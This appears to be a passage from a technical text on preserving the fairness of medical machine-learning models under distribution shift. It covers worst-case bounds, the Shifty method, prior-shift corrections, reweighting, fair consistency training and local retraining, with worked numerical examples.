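Developers often know something about a new population before anyone there uses the network. Public statistics may give its age and ethnic makeup, a disease registry may give its base rates, and a hospital can usually send images long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Each kind of knowledge allows a different remedy, and most of them assume that something else has stayed the same.

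| What the developer knows | What this allows | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the size of the shift | A worst-case limit on the gap | Depends on the kind of shift |
| The new mix of groups | A fairness test at that mix | The cases within each group |
| The new base rates | Corrected scores and new thresholds | How sick and healthy people look in each group |
| Unlabelled inputs | Reweighting, or training for stable predictions | The correct label for a given input |
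| Labelled local cases | Recalibration, group thresholds or retraining | Nothing, until the population changes again |

### A limit on the size of the shift

Sometimes a developer knows only that the new population won't differ from the old one by more than a certain amount. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen and colleagues calculate how large a fairness gap could then become. For a prevalence shift in two groups, their limit on the demographic parity gap is

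$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + B_A\,|\text{TPR}_A-\text{FPR}_A| + B_B\,|\text{TPR}_B-\text{FPR}_B|$$

where $B_A$ and $B_B$ are the largest changes in base rate that the developer considers possible in each group.

Suppose a network has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, there is no parity gap, and neither group's base rate will change by more than 10 percentage points. Each point of change in a group's base rate moves its positive rate by 0.7 points, so the parity gap can grow to at most 7 + 7 = 14 points. Like the bound behind robust fairness regularisation, this limit ignores the direction of the changes, so the gap reaches 14 points only if one base rate rises by 10 points and the other falls by 10. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the limit was very close to the actual gap when the groups' positive rates moved in opposite directions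 and too high when they moved together.

For a change in the inputs, let $\omega_g(x)$ be how many times as common an input $x$ is in the new population as in the old one, within group $g$, and let $q_g$ be the group's old positive rate. The change in the positive rate is the covariance between $\omega_g$ and the network's decisions in the old population. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

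$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{q_g(1-q_g)\,\text{Var}(\omega_g)}$$

This limit can be very loose. Suppose a network flags 24% of each group, and a new X-ray machine's share of the images rises from 10% to 20% in both groups. The limit is then 28 points, but if the images from each machine stay the same, the largest possible gap is 11 points. If the new machine's share rises to 90%, the limit is over 200 points, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100 points.

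Chen and colleagues compared both limits with the real changes in their census experiments on predicting income. From 2014 to 2018, when incomes changed more than the inputs did, the prevalence limit was higher than the real increase in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, where the inputs changed more, the other limit was useful only for some thresholds. The census data satisfy the assumptions only approximately, so the limits are not strict guarantees for them. Chen and colleagues also point out that a developer can't simply combine the two limits when both kinds of shift happen together.

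A developer can also train a network to withstand any shift up to a chosen size. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) penalises the strongest dependence between group and prediction that could arise in any distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. If the real shift is within that distance, the method limits the parity gap in the new population. It doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, and allowing for larger shifts can make the network less accurate.

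### The new mix of groups

A hospital may know the makeup of its future patients from a census or its appointment records. A change in the share of women does not by itself affect the gap between women and men, but a change in the age mix can, if the network treats the sexes more equally at some ages than at others.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a family of algorithms called Shifty for such cases. As Barrainkua and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

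1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Train a model on one part, with any method for fair training.
3. On the other part, calculate an upper limit on the model's unfairness at the new mix of groups, one that holds with high confidence.
4. Return the model if the limit is acceptable. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

For example, suppose a network misses different shares of sick women and sick men, and a hospital will accept a gap of up to 8 percentage points. The test data contain 2,000 sick patients of each sex, 20% of them aged 65 or over. The network misses 12% of younger women and 10% of younger men, but 24% of older women and 12% of older men. At the new hospital, half of the sick patients of each sex will be 65 or over.

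| | Old mix (20% older) | New mix (50% older) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap | 4 points | 7 points |
| Upper limit with 95% confidence | 5.7 points | 9.4 points |

The network passes at the old mix but fails at the new one, even though its estimated gap at the new mix is within the tolerance. With ten times as many test patients, the upper limit on that gap would fall to 7.8 points and the network would pass.

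Shifty also works if the hospital knows the new proportions only within a range, but it then has to allow for the worst mix in that range. The estimated gap is already 8 points when older patients make up 60% of the population, so if their share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the network would almost certainly fail however many patients the hospital tested.

Two teams have repeated the original experiments, and both found that the fairness guarantee held, but they reached different conclusions about accuracy. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, could not confirm the original claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough training data. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) added a new data set and a different classifier in *A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*. On their code page,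 *fact guarantee*, they report that Shifty never returned an unfair model and lost about 3% accuracy, which they consider minor.

The guarantee is useful only if Shifty returns a model reasonably often, because a method that always reported "no solution found" would also never return an unfair model. How often Shifty returns one depends on the amount of data and how strict the tolerance is. The test also assumes that patients of a given age look the same at both hospitals, so a new scanner would invalidate it.

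### New base rates within groups

If prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups, equalized odds still holds but demographic parity generally doesn't. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves both results and proposes a three-step method for restoring demographic parity. The developer needs no labelled cases from the new population, only the new inputs and each person's group.

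**Estimate each group's new base rate.** One way is to work backwards from the share of people the network flags:

$$\text{new base rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

If the network has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and it now flags 45% of group B, the new base rate is (45 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 50%. The developer can also start with the old base rate, correct every score to it, and use the average corrected score as the next estimate, repeating this until the estimate stops changing. The two methods performed about equally well in the paper's experiments.

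One can correct the scores with the formula that Kina and Petersen used for images with and without chest drains, applying it separately to each group with that group's new base rate as the reference.

**The developer can choose a threshold for each group.** The developer tries many positive rates, finds the thresholds that flag that share of every group, and keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error. The estimate doesn't need new labels either. If half of group B is sick and the network misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, its error rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%.

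The paper tested this on simulated data in which one group's base rate rose from 30% to 50% while the other's fell from 50% to 30%. In the table, the equalized odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and the last column is the gap in the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

| | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Gap among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
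| Unchanged classifier | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
| Group thresholds only | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| All three steps | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.9 |

Nearly all the improvement in parity comes from the group thresholds. The correction doesn't change the order of people within a group, so flagging the top 30% of a group selects the same people with or without it. For demographic parity, the new base rates matter only for choosing how many people to flag.

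Restoring parity also made the other two gaps much larger. A hospital that cares mainly about missed disease would have done better to leave the classifier unchanged. It could still use the corrected scores to tell patients their risk, because those scores are calibrated for the new population if the old scores were calibrated for the old one. But applying a single threshold to the corrected scores would make the error rates unequal, as at hospitals A and B.

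On Adult, the older collection of US census records, accuracy fell more when the new base rates were further apart. With base rates of 20% and 25%, the method cut the parity gap from 14.9 points to 0.4, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0%. With base rates of 15% and 40%, the gap fell from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. This fits the lower bound on errors under demographic parity, which rises with the difference in base rates.

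The paper created these shifts by resampling people within each combination of group and outcome, which guarantees that sick and healthy people look the same as before. In a real hospital, that assumption could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a new scanner raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 20%, while the true-positive rate stays at 80% and the base rate at 20%. The network now flags 32% of patients, so the formula, which still uses the old false-positive rate, gives a base rate of 31%. The developer would wrongly conclude that the disease had spread and raise everyone's score instead of fixing the false alarms.

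In the simulation, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the parity gap below 5 points. With 500 people, the estimated base rate of 50% in group B would have a standard error of about 3 points, even if the developer knew the network's error rates exactly. The standard error is larger for a less accurate network. If the true-positive rate were only 30 points higher than the false-positive rate, the same uncertainty about the share flagged would give a standard error of about 7 points.

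### Reweighting for a new mix of inputs

Unlabelled inputs can also show which kinds of cases have become more common. If the same input still implies the same chance of disease, a developer can make the old labelled cases resemble the new population by giving them different weights:

1. Train a classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs to predict which population an input comes from.
2. If the classifier gives an old case a probability $c$ of being new, give that case the weight $c/(1-c)$.
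3. Retrain the network on the weighted cases, or use them to estimate its fairness gap in the new population.

Suppose 10% of the old images and 50% of the new ones are blurred. Each blurred old image gets a weight of 5 and each sharp old image gets 0.56, so blurred images make up half of the total weight.

The uneven weights make the results less certain. An average estimated from 1,000 cases with these weights is about as precise as one estimated from 360 unweighted cases. The problem is worse in small groups. If the old data include 50 people from a group and five of their images are blurred, those five images account for half of the group's total weight.

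Reweighting can't help if the old data contain no blurred images, and An and colleagues see the same limit for new hospitals and new equipment. This kind of reweighting also fails after a prevalence shift, because the same image then implies a different risk.

Most versions require data on each person's sensitive attribute in both populations. *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* (Stan and Rostami, 2023) mentions an exception by Coston and colleagues (2019), who adjust the weights when only one of the two data sets records that attribute.

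### Making old and new representations alike

When the new inputs differ from the old ones, a developer can instead change how the network represents them. Stan and Rostami train a network on labelled old data while training an adversary to predict each person's group from the representation, as in the methods for removing demographic information. They also reduce the distance between the representations of the old and new populations, which they measure by projecting both onto random lines and comparing the two distributions along each line. Finally, they repeat the adversarial training with people from the new population, whose groups must be known.

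The aim is to give the decision-making part of the network familiar representations, even when the scanner is unfamiliar. But if the populations' base rates differ, making their representations identical causes errors, as it does with two demographic groups. If 40% of the old patients and 10% of the new ones are sick, a network that classifies the old patients perfectly will flag 40% of the new ones too, and at least three-quarters of those flags will be wrong.

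### Training for stable predictions

Another method that uses unlabelled images is An and colleagues' fair consistency regularisation. It trains a network to give the same answer for an image and for cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of it. A new camera that changes such details should then do less harm. The method also tries to make the answers equally stable in every group, because a network that stays accurate with a new camera for only one group would become unfair.

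Training combines the usual loss and an adversarial fairness penalty on labelled old images with the following steps on unlabelled images from both populations:

1. A copy of the network from the previous round, the teacher, predicts a label for each image.
2. The method keeps only the labels of which the teacher is confident.
3. The network learns to give the same label to an altered version of the image.
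4. Each combination of group and predicted label gets a weight that is inversely proportional to its number of confident labels.
5. The improved network becomes the next teacher.

If the teacher makes confident predictions for 100 images in each of three combinations and 20 in the fourth, the fourth gets 62.5% of the weight and the others get 12.5% each. The reasoning is that a network with few confident predictions for a group is probably also unstable on that group.

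#### What the theorem assumes

An and colleagues prove an upper limit on the equalized odds gap under three main assumptions. The first is that no image could belong to two groups or have two correct labels. The second is that the images within each combination of group and label are well connected, meaning that alterations link any small set of them to a set more than three times as large. The third is that a teacher exists that is wrong on less than a third of the images in every combination, taking the old and new populations together.

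The middle assumption lets labels spread from old images to new ones. If some alteration of an old image looks nearly the same as some alteration of a new one, a network whose predictions are stable under these alterations must give both images the same label. A chain of such matches can connect one hospital's images to another's, but only if some alteration resembles the effect of the new scanner.

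The limit is

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\left(\gamma + \mu + c\,R\right)$$

where $c$ measures how well connected the images are, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between the teacher's error rates in any two combinations, $\mu$ is the share of images on which the network may disagree with the teacher, and $R$ is the share of unstable predictions in the worst combination. The gap here is the average of the gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates.

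For example, suppose the teacher is wrong on 15% to 20% of images in each combination, so $\gamma$ is 5 points. If $c$ is 5, $\mu$ is 15% and $R$ is 2%, the limit on the gap is 15 points, three times the largest gap the teacher itself could have. The limit is for an equal mixture of the old and new populations, so the gap in the new one could reach 30 points if the old one has none. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to keep predictions stable in every group than as a guarantee of fairness.

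#### Results on faces and census records

In the main experiment, An and colleagues trained networks to recognise sex in photographs from the UTKFace collection, then tested them on another, FairFace. They measured gaps between racial groups in percentage points.

| Training method | Gap, UTKFace | Accuracy, FairFace | Gap, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.8 | 74.5% | 9.9 |
| Adversarial fairness penalty | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
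| Penalty and aligned representations | 2.7 | 74.3% | 8.3 |
| Penalty and ordinary consistency training | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| Penalty and fair consistency training | 2.6 | 85.5% | 5.7 |

The fairness penalty halved the gap on familiar photographs but barely changed it on new ones. Ordinary consistency training improved accuracy by more than 9 points but had little effect on the gap. Only the version that balances the groups improved both accuracy and the gap.

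Aligned representations did better with another fairness penalty. The gap on FairFace was then 5.3 points, about the same as with fair consistency training (5.4), but accuracy was 10 points lower and varied more across combinations of race and sex.

An and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Giving every combination the same fixed weight raised the gap on FairFace from 5.7 to 7.7 points. Keeping the first teacher throughout lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 79.1%. Using only cropping and flipping lowered accuracy to 77.3% but did not widen the gap, so the choice of alterations seems to matter more for accuracy than for fairness.

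Choosing the image alterations requires knowledge of how the new population will differ. In the experiment with coloured solids, fair consistency training remained accurate and fair when the objects changed from small to large, while ordinary and fair training both failed. But An and colleagues knew that size would change and chose cropping and padding, which alter an object's apparent size. A hospital would need alterations that mimic its scanner's effect on images without hiding the disease, and the researchers did not test the method on medical images.

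Suitable alterations are also harder to find for tabular data, because a small change to someone's age or working hours may change the correct answer. An and colleagues added random noise to census records and trained a small neural network on the California records to predict income in other states. Compared with the fairness penalty alone, their method made predictions fairer in most of those states and slightly more accurate. They acknowledge that the limited choice of alterations restricts the method on such data.

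### Retraining on local cases

With labelled cases from the new population, a developer can measure a gap directly, without assuming which kind of shift has occurred. The developer can then recalibrate the scores, choose new thresholds or retrain the model. Recalibration and new thresholds need the least data, but they usually leave the order of patients within a group unchanged, so they usually can't help if the model ranks one group's patients poorly. Retraining may help in that case.

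*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model before and after local retraining. The model, a logistic regression rather than a neural network, predicts whether surgical patients will still be receiving opioids 90 to 180 days after an operation. The researchers developed it on Stanford patients and tested it on 397,150 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration.

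| | Stanford model, Stanford patients | Stanford model, veterans | Retrained model, veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with prolonged use | 14.7% | 34.3% | about 34% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Retraining more than made up for the loss. Part of the improvement may come from the larger training set, which had about nine times as many patients as the original.

The gaps that persisted after retraining were mostly between clinical groups rather than demographic ones. Before retraining, the AUROC among veterans was 0.68 for patients who had not recently taken opioids and 0.63 for those who had. It was 0.71 for patients with mild additional illnesses and 0.69 for those with severe ones. The difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients was 0.02 before retraining, and the researchers don't list it among those that remained.

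A model's AUROC can be lower within a clinical group even when the model fits that group well. Earlier opioid use strongly predicts later use, so it helps the model rank patients across the whole population, but it helps much less among people who have all taken opioids. Consistent with this, the original model's AUROC was lower within each of these two groups than among all veterans. More local data of the same kind would not remove this difference, though more detailed information about earlier use might.

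A clearer problem is that the Stanford model also underestimated the risk of many veterans who had taken opioids before. A single correction for all patients might not fix this, so the researchers recommend checking calibration in each subgroup. They also suggest separate models for patients with and without earlier opioid use.

They judged the model's usefulness by its net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts a penalty for each false positive:

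$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, a false alarm subtracts a quarter as much net benefit as a true positive adds. Treating everyone stops having a positive net benefit when the threshold reaches the base rate, whatever the model predicts. For patients with earlier opioid use, that point rose from about 0.2 at Stanford to about 0.5 among veterans, so about half of these veterans had the outcome. The researchers see the rise as a sign that fairness requires more than better performance, but it doesn't show that the model served these veterans badly.

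Retraining also teaches a model the local habits that shaped the labels. The outcome in this study is a new prescription, which depends on the doctor as well as the patient. If doctors in one region prescribed less to one group for the same pain, a retrained model would learn to predict that, and a test against the same records would not show it as an error.

### Group labels and small groups

These methods need different information about groups, and a hospital may not have it. If the old data record the relevant attributes, Shifty needs only the new proportions, which public statistics can supply. A hospital has to know each new patient's group to choose separate thresholds or apply the corrections for prevalence. Fair consistency training also needs the groups of the unlabelled people, but the finished network can make predictions without group information. Recording sensitive attributes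 raises privacy concerns, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* acknowledges, and several of the large X-ray collections don't record race at all.

Even with complete records, a group may have too few people. To estimate a true-positive rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 250 sick patients from that group. If 10% of the group is sick and the group makes up 3% of all patients, the hospital would need labelled records from more than 80,000 patients. Estimating the group's base rate from 500 unlabelled people would take about 17,000 patients and no diagnoses, but the hospital would have to assume that sick and healthy people look the same as before.

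With fewer cases, a local correction can make a group worse off. Suppose a hospital has only 20 sick patients from a small group and picks the threshold that would have caught 16 of them, or 80%. Among future sick patients from that group, the threshold will typically catch a share about 9 points above or below 80%. If the common threshold left a gap of 5 points, this separate threshold would be more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it. In the intensive-care experiments, by contrast, a single recalibration fitted mostly to White patients helped them more reliably than anyone else. A hospital with few patients in a group therefore has to choose between a correction based on too little data and one based mainly on patients from other groups.
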